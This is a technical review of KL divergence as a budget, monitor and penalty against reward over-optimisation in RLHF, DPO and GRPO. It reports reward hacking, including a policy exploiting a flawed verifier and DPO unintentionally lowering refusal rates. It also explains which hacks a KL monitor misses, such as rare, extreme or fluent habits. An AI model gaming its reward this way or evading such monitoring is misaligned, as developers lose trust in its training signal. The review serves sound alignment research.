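Stopping at a quarter of the best KL loses 15% of the gain, while running to four times the best KL loses 39%. At 7.4 times the best KL the policy is no better than the reference model, and beyond that it is worse. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies therefore loses less by stopping early than by stopping late, which is a good argument for a KL budget.

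Gao and colleagues also tested this kind of formula on data it had not been fitted to. In best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold gain follows $d(a - bd)$. The researchers chose that form using values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran the experiment up to 60,000 (about 10 nats) and found that the later results agreed with it.

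They explain the fall by separating two kinds of error in a reward model. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold score, half of any gain in the proxy score is real and half is noise. The policy then improves more slowly than its proxy score, but it never gets worse. Such noise therefore can't explain the fall, which they attribute mostly to responses outside the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. A KL budget is meant to prevent this failure.

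Further support comes from runs with different KL penalties, which had the same gold score whenever they reached the same KL. The penalty therefore had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

### Reward at equal KL

If KL is a budget, methods should be compared by what they achieve at the same KL. Rafailov and colleagues did this in their film-review experiment, training GPT-2-large in 22 runs. To control how far each method moved from the reference model, they varied the target KL for PPO (3, 6, 9 or 12 nats) and β for DPO (0.05, 0.1, 1 or 5). Every 100 steps they measured the average true reward and the average sequence KL on test prompts. The highest rewards a method reaches at each KL form its reward–KL frontier.

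DPO had the highest reward at every KL, even compared with PPO runs that trained directly on the true reward. Ranking the methods by final reward alone could have hidden this, because a method can gain a little reward by moving much further from the reference policy. The experiment is less informative about over-optimisation, because its preference labels came from the true reward and so contained little error for a policy to exploit.

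### Win-rates under DPO, IPO and SLiC

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* extended the question to methods that have no separate reward model. The experiments compared DPO with two relatives, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). All three use the gap $z$ between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, but with different losses:

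- **DPO:** $-\log\sigma(z)$, which keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the gap grows.
- **IPO:** $(z-1)^2$, which is lowest at a gap of 1 and pulls larger gaps back.
- **SLiC:** $\max(0,\,1-z)$, which is zero for any gap of 1 or more.

At a gap of 3, the DPO loss is 0.05 and minimising it still widens the gap, the IPO loss is 4 and minimising it narrows the gap, and the SLiC loss has zero gradient.

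The researchers trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs from the TL;DR dataset. They trained a model for each of the 63 combinations of seven β values, three losses and three model sizes. Each run lasted one epoch (one pass through the data), and they saved intermediate checkpoints. They then used a version of GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, presenting each pair in random order.

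Win-rate rose and then fell as KL increased under all three losses. Runs with a small β moved furthest from the reference model, and most of them reached their best win-rate after a quarter of the epoch (about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates at a batch size of 128). Their KL then kept rising while their win-rate declined, so evaluating only the final model would have missed the best checkpoint.

Model size and the choice of loss both affected KL and over-optimisation. With the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL than the larger models, performed worse and began to over-optimise almost immediately. DPO and SLiC behaved similarly. IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimisation.

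The usual training metrics gave no comparable signal. Implicit-reward accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the model's implicit reward ranks the chosen response higher. It had little or no relation to win-rate for DPO and SLiC. For IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both, and the relation disappeared among models of the same size. The training loss was no more useful, since a model can fit the stored pairs in many ways that lead to very different new responses.

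Win-rate tracked KL closely. The formula from Gao and colleagues, with win-rate in place of gold reward, had half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL fitted about as well as the formula, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win-rate as KL grows, but they don't establish the curve's exact shape. The same pattern appeared when reverse KL was replaced with forward KL, estimated from the implicit rewards of held-out chosen responses. When that approximation holds, a DPO developer can roughly locate a model on the curve from log-probabilities alone, without generating text.

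Individual points on these curves are noisy. With 256 prompts, a win-rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a drop of 4 points between two checkpoints could easily be chance. The case depends on the pattern repeating across losses, model sizes and values of β. Noise alone would scatter the best checkpoints across the epoch, but most of them came early. The researchers also saw the pattern with DPO and SLiC on Gemma2-2b, trained on a dialogue dataset, so it is not limited to the Pythia models or to summarisation.

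### Making DPO stop by itself

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, proposed a reason why DPO over-optimises. Near the start of training, the DPO loss is approximately the sum of a term that widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses and a term that penalises the square of that gap. If the responses came from the current policy, the second term would pull the policy towards the reference model just as a KL penalty does. But the stored responses come from the reference model, so the pull weakens as the policy moves away. In a small example with four possible answers, the pull no longer resembled that of a KL penalty at low β, and could even act in the opposite direction.

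IS-DPO, the proposed remedy, multiplies the loss on each pair by an importance weight. Each response has a ratio, the policy's probability of that response divided by the reference model's, and the weight is the product of the two ratios. The method caps the weights to limit their variance. At the start of training every weight is 1. If the log-ratios fall to −2 for the chosen response and −4 for the rejected one, the weight is $e^{-6}$, or about 0.0025, and the pair barely affects training. Updates therefore shrink as the policy leaves the region that the data cover.

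Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B with the same summarisation task. A "golden" reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so the gold measure was known exactly. At β = 0.01, most of the other methods reached their best win-rate after 30–40% of the data and then declined as KL rose. IS-DPO levelled off near a √KL of 5.5 (about 30 nats) and did not decline, although it used no evaluation set to decide when to stop.

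This result supports the idea of a limit on distance, but the figure of 30 nats resulted from the weighting and the data and was not chosen in advance. At β = 0.1, IS-DPO moved further from the reference model than its competitors and achieved a higher win-rate, so an alarm set at the competitors' KL would have gone off during the best run.

The gains were smaller when the judge had not supplied the labels. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen answers 74.0% of the time, and ordinary DPO's answers 71.1% of the time.

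### KL and forgetting

A KL budget might also protect abilities that training does not target. Fine-tuning on a new task often damages old skills (catastrophic forgetting). In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that KL measured only on prompts from the new task predicted the amount of forgetting. This is useful because nobody can test a model on everything it could do before.

"RL's Razor" (Shenfeld et al., 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then testing it on unrelated benchmarks. The GRPO runs used a binary reward and no KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, GRPO preserved more of the old abilities and stayed closer to the original model.

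The often-quoted R² of 0.96 for the link between KL and forgetting comes from a much simpler experiment than the one on language models. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve explains. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to tell odd from even handwritten digits and measured how much it forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. Forward KL gave an R² of 0.96 and reverse KL 0.93, while the size of the change in the network's weights gave at most 0.58. For the language models, the R² was 0.71, which leaves 29% of the variation unexplained. They attribute the difference to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls KL on new-task data a "powerful instrument" for estimating forgetting and presents 0.96 as a general result, but 0.71 is the relevant figure for a language model.

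The simple experiment did test directly whether a larger KL causes more forgetting. Many labellings of the digits satisfied the odd–even task, and the researchers computed the one that required the smallest KL from the original network. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers deliberately varied the KL while keeping the task the same.

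*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that GRPO causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. The paper tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. It attributes the difference to training on the policy's own responses.

Results for offline preference training are less clear. Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, a relative of DPO, on the science questions. At the same accuracy, SimPO moved the model further from the original than GRPO did and caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested DPO itself. They adapted seven models of up to 80 billion parameters to legal and medical work and measured the change on 28 existing benchmarks. DPO reduced scores by 2.4% on average, against 12.7% for supervised instruction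 tuning, and by 2.7% in a controlled comparison with matched training conditions. The two results may be compatible, because DPO's loss includes a reference model and SimPO's does not.

However, an average can hide serious losses. In the same experiments, DPO lowered some model families' scores on multilingual tests by about 9%. Thede and colleagues tried GRPO only on medium-sized models in the legal domain. Its average was similar to DPO's, but some models lost more of their ability to follow formats and protocols. A developer could not tell from a single KL value measured on legal prompts which of these abilities had declined.

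Forgetting is also a different problem from over-optimisation. A policy can lose its skill in another language while its answers to the training task are still improving. Forgetting may therefore become serious at a KL well below or well above the one at which the gold reward peaks, so a KL budget that prevents one problem may not prevent the other.

### Why no threshold carries over

The experiments agree that too much optimisation pressure eventually hurts, but they do not agree on a number. The law itself shows how sensitive the peak is. In terms of KL, it lies at

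$$D^*_{\mathrm{KL}} = e^{\,2(a/b - 1)}$$

With $a = 1$, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20, and raising $b$ to 0.6 moves it to 3.8. Gao and colleagues found that $b$ falls steadily as the proxy reward model grows, while $a$ hardly changes. A KL budget that is right for a small reward model would therefore stop training too early with a large one.

Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL, but in the Pythia experiments the smallest model over-optimised far sooner than the others. The results probably differ because PPO uses a separate reward model, whose flaws don't depend on the size of the policy. In DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a smaller policy means a weaker reward model.

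The amount of preference data changes the budget as well. In the simplified model of Aouad and colleagues, the number of comparisons $M$ limits the achievable gain alongside the KL budget $K$:

$$\text{gain} \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, and $p$ is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further brings no more guaranteed benefit, so the budget should grow with the logarithm of the data. Doubling the number of comparisons adds about 0.7 nats to the budget, and going from 600 to 300,000 adds about 6. The formula cannot set the budget for a real run, because $p$ is an idealisation that nobody can measure directly.

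Their experiments support the dependence on data, with some limits. Across proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest gold reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, with an R² of 0.99 for the smallest proxy. A fit using $\ln M$ was almost as good for that proxy. These fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs. The researchers tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of stored responses, and left policy training for future work.

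Fresh feedback would shift the peak further still. Gao and colleagues considered splitting training into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model trained on new data. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances $d$ add up across rounds, the total gain is $d\,(a - b\ln d + b\ln k)$. This peaks at $k$ times the original $d^*$, and so at $k^2$ times the original KL. Two rounds would move the peak in the earlier example from 7.4 nats to about 30. The researchers derived this from their law without testing it, but it shows why the age of the reward model matters when interpreting a KL value.

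PPO used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same gain, so a KL value that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. This matters for GRPO in particular, because none of the experiments that located a peak used it. They used PPO, best-of-n sampling, DPO and related methods, with policies of at most 7 billion parameters.

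### KL as a coordinate for early stopping

The larger problem with using KL as an alarm is that it also rises in successful runs. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and this pattern did not change when the gold reward began to fall. Within a single run, then, a developer learns little more from KL than from the step count. KL is more useful for comparing runs with different learning rates or penalties, because their step counts are not comparable but the gold reward may still depend on KL in the same way.

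KL is therefore best used as a coordinate, a position on a curve that the developer has already measured. This takes some pilot runs. The developer trains with several values of β, saves checkpoints often in the first quarter of the data, and measures both KL and a gold score for each. Rewriting the law as

$$\frac{R}{d} = a - b\ln d$$

turns the fit into a straight line, with slope $-b$ and intercept $a$. Later runs with the same model, loss, data and type of prompt can then stop near the estimated peak without a full gold evaluation at every checkpoint.

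The pilot runs need to go past the peak, so that the developer has checkpoints on both sides and can measure the fall instead of extrapolating to it. Suppose the true coefficients are 1 and 0.5, and a developer measures gains of 1.20 at 2.25 nats and 1.31 at 4 nats. The line through these points correctly places the peak at about 7.4 nats. If noise lowers the second measurement to 1.25, an error of about 4%, the estimated peak moves to about 4.4 nats.

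The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping at an estimate of the peak that is wrong by a factor of two loses only 5–8% of the gain. For a gain of 15 percentage points in win-rate, this is about one point, which a test with 256 prompts could not detect. Overestimating the peak by a factor of four would reduce the gain by nearly 6 points, so a cautious developer should stop slightly below the estimated peak.

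The developer has to repeat the calibration against the gold score after changing the reward model, the loss or the size of the policy, or after adding preference pairs, because each of these changes can move the peak. Gao and colleagues expect that their law may break down for policies capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, which the policies they studied were too weak to do.

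## The view that KL cannot tell good drift from bad

Stopping at a calibrated KL value works only if later runs move away from the reference model in the same direction as the pilot runs did. KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, regardless of whether its responses have improved. Suppose a reference model checks its arithmetic in 1% of its answers to mathematics problems, and in another 1% skips the check but assures the reader that the result is correct. Training could make either behaviour universal and reach the same KL in both cases.

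### The price of the cheapest hack

Let $q$ be the probability that the reference model shows some behaviour in its response to a prompt, and $\alpha$ the probability that the policy does. Grouping the responses into those with the behaviour and those without it gives a lower bound on the divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \ \ge\ \alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{q} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q}$$

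The two sides are equal when the policy changes only how often it shows the behaviour and leaves everything else in proportion. Any other change adds to the KL. If the behaviour becomes universal, $\alpha$ is 1 and the second term vanishes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \ \ge\ -\ln q$$

If the reference model shows a behaviour in 1% of responses, a policy that always shows it has a KL divergence from the reference of at least 4.6 nats, or about 0.015 nats per token over a 300-token response. Each tenfold drop in the starting frequency adds another 2.3 nats. The bound holds for each prompt separately, so if the frequency varies between prompts, the minimum average KL is higher than the average frequency suggests. For example, a behaviour that appears in 1.99% of responses on half the prompts and 0.01% on the other half still averages 1%, but the minimum average KL is 6.6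 nats.

Ordinary training often moves models further than 4.6 nats. Amini and colleagues' film-review model moved 6.8 nats, enough for a behaviour found in one in 860 of the reference model's responses to appear in all of them. Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 8 nats, and IS-DPO levelled off near 30 nats. A developer who halted training at 4 nats would have stopped all of these runs, but one who allowed 10 nats could miss a hack that began in 1% of responses.

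Hacks that training finds also tend to require little KL, because a policy is more likely to learn a hack that it already produces often, as in *Which Loopholes Get Found*. In an extreme case, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a model with GRPO against a flawed verifier, an automatic check that accepts or rejects each answer. The model already exploited the flaw before training, when the verifier accepted 69.5% of its test answers but only 30.5% were correct. After 20 rounds of training and 320 sampled responses, acceptance had risen to 99.4% and correctness had fallen to 2.2%, with the same pattern in all five seeds. Wrong answers that the verifier accepted had grown from 39% of the output to 97%. By the bound above, that shift could take as little as about 0.8 nats of KL.

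### Mislabelled pairs and small divergence

In DPO the proxy reward comes from a finite set of labelled pairs, and some labels are wrong by chance. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, distinguish two resulting failures. In Type I reward hacking, a poor response that the dataset barely covers happens to win a comparison, and the policy learns to favour it. In Type II, a good response that the dataset barely covers happens to lose, and the policy learns to avoid it and ends up worse than the initial model. This use of "reward hacking" is broader than usual, because sampling noise can cause these failures without the policy learning any trick.

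They prove that both can happen in a problem with three possible responses and true rewards between 0 and 1. In the Type I case, more than half of the data covers the best response. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that is worse by 1 point wins 27% of its comparisons, and one such win can be enough to mislead DPO. With a probability of at least 10%, DPO's final policy has a true reward more than 0.15 below that of the best available policy, whatever the value of β and however many pairs the dataset contains. In the Type II case, the starting model is already the best available policy, and DPO lowers its true reward by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%.

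The policies in these proofs can make no response more than $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely as another. If the starting model gives the three responses equal probability, as in the illustration for the Type I proof, every such policy is within 0.12 nats of it, which is too close to trigger any KL alarm in practical use.

These proofs show that such problems exist, but not how closely real preference data resembles them. The source of the data also matters. Rashidinejad and Tian note that their result does not contradict a guarantee for χPO, a relative of DPO with a stronger divergence penalty, because that guarantee assumes that the responses in the dataset came from the starting model. Developers often use pairs written by other models instead. A policy can then stay near the starting model and still rely on responses the data barely cover, or move far from it towards responses the data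 cover well, which a KL penalty would discourage. Rashidinejad and Tian's own method gives less weight to poorly covered responses and softens labels that look untrustworthy. It beat DPO by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2.0.

### Rewards with extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a different kind of error. It writes the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality of a response and $X$ is the error. Its results depend on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$, and light-tailed otherwise.

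If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can reach any average reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. For example, it can add at least 10 points to the average reward by behaving like the reference model except in a small share of responses, $10/t$, whose reward exceeds $t$. The table gives the KL for two reference models, a heavy-tailed one where rewards exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ and a light-tailed one where they do so with probability $e^{-t}$.

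| Reward threshold $t$ | Share of responses above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 10.0 nats |

When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can get the same gain in proxy reward with almost no KL divergence by making the hack rarer and more extreme. If true quality is light-tailed, it can't improve much at such a small KL, so nearly all of the gain is error. Making the hack rarer and more extreme does not reduce the KL needed when the proxy reward is light-tailed.

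The theorem requires only that the reward has a finite average. It proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training would find them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both reward and KL would grow. The theorem can't apply to a bounded reward, so it doesn't cover a verifier that returns 0 or 1 or a judge that scores from 1 to 5. When the researchers sampled rewards from two open reward models, using up to 30,000 token sequences, the distributions looked mostly light-tailed.

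They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality is light-tailed but unbounded, then lowering β raises true quality without limit. Real reward models probably violate the independence assumption. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which quality follows a standard normal distribution and the reward model is exact, except on responses within one standard deviation of average quality, where its errors average zero at every level of quality and have a standard deviation of 2. The responses with the very highest proxy scores are mediocre ones with large positive errors, so as selection on the proxy gets stronger, average quality eventually returns to where it started. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence of this kind, more than heavy tails, explains the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. For most DPO and GRPO runs, dependence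 between error and quality is therefore a current problem, and heavy-tailed error is a risk for future rewards.

### Many policies with the same DPO loss

A further weakness of DPO is that its loss constrains only the stored responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* illustrates this with one prompt and three possible responses. The dataset contains two contradictory pairs, one preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ and the other $y_2$ to $y_1$. If the reference model gives these two responses equal probability, the loss is lowest when the policy does too, whatever the probability of $y_3$. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) therefore has the same loss as every policy between it and (0, 0, 1), including (0, 0, 1) itself, which always gives $y_3$ even though that response appears in neither pair.

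Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of one third. The first policy's KL from the reference is 0.41 nats and the second's is 1.10, so KL distinguishes the two policies but doesn't show which is better. If $y_3$ is an excellent answer, the policy with the higher KL is the better one.

This construction relies on contradictory labels, but a second experiment used just one preference pair. In it, a recurrent network chose among three actions at each step of a small tree. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the chosen sequence, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC. Under all three losses, the probability of the sequences in the data fell during training, and a substantial share of that probability moved to sequences outside the data.

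### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the probability of the chosen responses while the preference loss improves. Sometimes the probability shifts to responses with the opposite meaning. The paper calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The fall in "rewards/chosen" that DPO trainers log looks the same in both cases.

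In the simplest test, DPO trained a model on a single prompt, where it had to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. This happens because models represent each token as a vector, and early in DPO training on one pair, a token gains probability to the extent that its vector aligns with the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so the subtraction can remove much of their shared negative meaning, and what remains may point towards "Yes".

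The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more often. Each model wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a reward model chose between responses of the same kind. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. On the training prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

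The lower bound on the KL that a hack requires applies here too. Raising the share of compliant responses from 25.6% to 66.6%, as happened with Llama, requires a KL of at least 0.37 nats. The minimum for Gemma is 0.17 nats. The trained models' actual KL was probably higher, but a reversal of the training goal on this scale does not need a large KL.

Razin and colleagues derived a score that identifies the pairs responsible. A model computes its next-token probabilities from a vector called a hidden embedding. Let $h^+$ be the sum of these vectors over all positions in the chosen response, and $h^-$ the sum for the rejected response. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

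$$\text{CHES} = \langle h^+, h^- \rangle - \|h^+\|^2$$

where the first term is the inner product of the two sums. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. If $h^+$ is (2, 0), a rejected response with $h^-$ = (0, 2) scores −4 and one with (2, 1) scores 0. One with (4, 0) scores 4, because it points the same way and is longer. To avoid penalising long rejected responses, the researchers normalised the score by length before using it to filter data.

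Computing the score takes one pass over the dataset before training starts. It was tested by training models on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more probability its chosen responses lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups the chosen responses became more likely. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the two responses and the similarity of their final embeddings, did not predict displacement. In the safety experiment, training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised scores prevented the fall in refusals and raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. Effective filtering therefore discarded at least 85% of this dataset, although a set with fewer near-identical pairs might lose less.

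### What a KL penalty preserves in GRPO

GRPO scores new responses from the policy, so probability cannot drift unnoticed to unscored responses. However, its KL penalty preserves the reference model's mix of right and wrong answers among those the verifier accepts. When the verifier gives every accepted answer a reward of 1, the exact solution of the objective weights the reference probability of each one by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model gives a correct answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 5% of the time, the ratio between them stays at four to one for every β.

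Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested whether this mix is worth preserving. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with 100 possible two-digit answers, few enough to compute every probability exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the verifier's error rate fixed. Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong, averaged over problems.

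Training without a KL penalty could shift that mix in either direction. When the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, the wrong share fell to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the wrong share averaged 16%, although results varied widely between seeds. The contrast was clearer in sampled GRPO with groups of eight, where the wrong share fell by 10 percentage points at one extreme and rose by 66 at the other.

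This happens because all problems share the same model parameters. Training on a problem where the verifier accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely on every problem, and training on one where the verifier rejects it makes it less likely. Roughly, the wrong answer spreads if the verifier accepts it more often than it accepts the model's answers overall. Li and colleagues tested this by giving each problem its own copy of the model, and the number of problems sharing a wrong answer then made almost no difference.

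The penalty's effect was clearest when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem. Raising β to 0.3 returned the share of accepted answers that were wrong to its starting value and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. With 12.8% of accepted answers wrong, accuracy cannot exceed about 87% even if the verifier accepts everything, and the rest of the loss comes from answers it still rejects. The same penalty should help when training would otherwise spread a shared wrong answer. A KL near zero is reassuring only if the reference model's own mix of right and wrong answers is acceptable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about divergence penalties in general. When the reference policy is weak, a strong penalty limits performance and a weak one leaves room to exploit errors in the reward.

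For a developer, the more useful finding may be which verifier errors to fix first. Li and colleagues compared two verifier patches that removed the same number of wrong accepted answers. One fixed an error shared by all problems, and the other fixed scattered errors. At one learning rate, accuracy was 38 points higher with the shared error fixed. The verifier's own reward was at least 0.973 under both patches, so monitoring the training reward would not have revealed the lower accuracy.

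The model is tiny, the researchers planted the wrong answers through supervised training, and they ran the KL experiment with exact gradients instead of sampled groups. Whether the share of wrong answers rose or fell also depended on the learning rate. The exact solution applies to a model of any size, but the 16-point loss of accuracy is specific to this setting.

### What a KL limit still rules out

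Defenders of KL can answer that the same bound limits how far a rare behaviour can spread. Reverse KL becomes very large when the policy often does something that the reference model almost never does, as *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) notes for GRPO. The table gives the largest share of responses that can show a behaviour within a given KL budget.

| Frequency under the reference model | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 5 nats |
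|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 36% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 41% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.5% | 4.3% | 20% |

A tight KL budget does limit the policy, but 5 nats, which is modest for a long response, still allows a behaviour with a one-in-a-trillion chance under the reference policy to appear in up to a fifth of responses. If a single occurrence would be serious, such as a leaked password, all of these ceilings are too high to be useful except perhaps those in the first column, and even that column allows the behaviour in one response in 200.

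A KL monitor is best at detecting gibberish. Kwa and colleagues used a search algorithm to find token sequences that one reward model scored highly. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2. Using it in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.03. A KL monitor would catch such a hack at once. It is poor at catching fluent, plausible habits that the reference model already has, such as padding or unearned confidence.

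Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, question whether a KL limit protects even against rare behaviour. They agree that it keeps very bad outcomes unlikely if they are unlikely under the reference model. But the reference model only imitates the people who wrote its training data, and in an unfamiliar situation a good imitator should be uncertain and give some probability to actions those people would never take. A policy with zero KL from the reference model may therefore still have an infinite KL from the people the model imitates.

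Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis there is another that agrees with it until some unprecedented event and then pursues the reward. No earlier data can distinguish the two, so the second keeps a weight of at least $2^{-\Delta}$ relative to the first, where $\Delta$ is the number of extra bits needed to describe the switch. If 20 extra bits suffice, setting $q = 2^{-\Delta}$ in the $-\ln q$ bound shows that the switch adds at most about 14 nats of KL over the agent's whole lifetime. More training data hardly changes this. Real language models only approximate such an imitator, but Cohen and colleagues did find that Mixtral, an open model, tended to keep some probability on simple behaviours, and that a policy trained with a KL penalty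 towards it exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

A sudden rise in KL is still worth investigating, because when a policy adopts a new habit within a few updates, the whole resulting increase in KL occurs in those updates. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes such a run, in which a first version of GRPO gained reward briefly and then collapsed. KL rose while responses shrank towards the minimum length, consistent with the policy having learned to cut answers short. With a length floor, training was stable and KL stayed close to zero. When KL jumps, the developer should compare responses from the checkpoints on either side of the jump. Gradual growth of a habit that was already common causes no such jump.

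## The view that GRPO can do without a KL penalty

If KL divergence cannot distinguish good drift from bad, penalising it may do more harm than good, and many developers who train with GRPO now leave the penalty out. DeepSeekMath's original GRPO, from 2024, had a KL penalty with β set to 0.04. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, dropped it. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, describes a GRPO-based method that also omits it. According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. The open-source library open-instruct still applies a KL penalty with a fixed β of 0.05.

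The argument applies only to GRPO and its relatives. DPO's loss contains the reference model's probabilities, so a method without the reference model would no longer be DPO.

### Faster learning

*GLM-5* removes the KL penalty "to accelerate RL improvement" but gives no figure for the gain. Under GRPO's objective, the penalty could slow learning when every response in a group gets the same reward. All the advantages are then zero, so only the KL term is left, and the update pulls the policy back towards the reference model without teaching it anything about the task.

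Bay and Yearick give the probability of a uniform group as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the policy's chance of solving the prompt and $G$ is the group size. With groups of eight, a prompt the policy solves 95% of the time produces a uniform group 66% of the time. Most updates on prompts the policy has nearly mastered would therefore work against what it has learned. Trainers that discard uniform groups avoid this problem.

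Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, varied the KL coefficient β when training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on Countdown. In this game, the model has to find a series of arithmetic steps that reaches a target number. GRPO was most accurate with β at 0.0075 and 0.01. Raising β to 0.04, DeepSeekMath's value, made the model significantly worse, but reducing it below 0.0075 brought no improvement.

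### Rewards that a program can check

Lambert's second reason is that verifiable rewards, such as a test of the final answer, are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. A reward model's scores can keep rising as the text gets stranger, whereas a checker that returns 0 or 1 gives no further reward once an answer passes.

In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective with a reward of 0 or 1, lowering β moves the best policy towards the reference model restricted to the answers that pass. The best policy's KL divergence from the reference model therefore never exceeds $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the reference model's chance of passing. For a problem that the reference model solves one time in ten, this limit is 2.3 nats. With an unbounded reward model, lowering β can keep moving the policy further from the reference model.

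At β = 0 this limit disappears, because every policy that always passes scores equally well on the objective, however far it is from the reference model. Dropping the penalty therefore means relying on training to find a nearby solution without it. Lambert argues that training tends to do this, since a policy that learns from its own responses has little chance to reinforce text it would never write. The GRPO runs in *RL's Razor* support this, because they had no KL penalty and still stayed closer to the original model than supervised fine-tuning did, but they do not show how much closer a penalty would have kept them.

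### Divergence from the sampling model

The third reason concerns a different kind of drift, between the policy and the model that generates its training responses. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) describes this model as typically a slightly stale copy of the policy, run on software built for fast generation. The two can therefore differ because the policy has been updated since the copy was made, and because the generation and training software give different numerical results.

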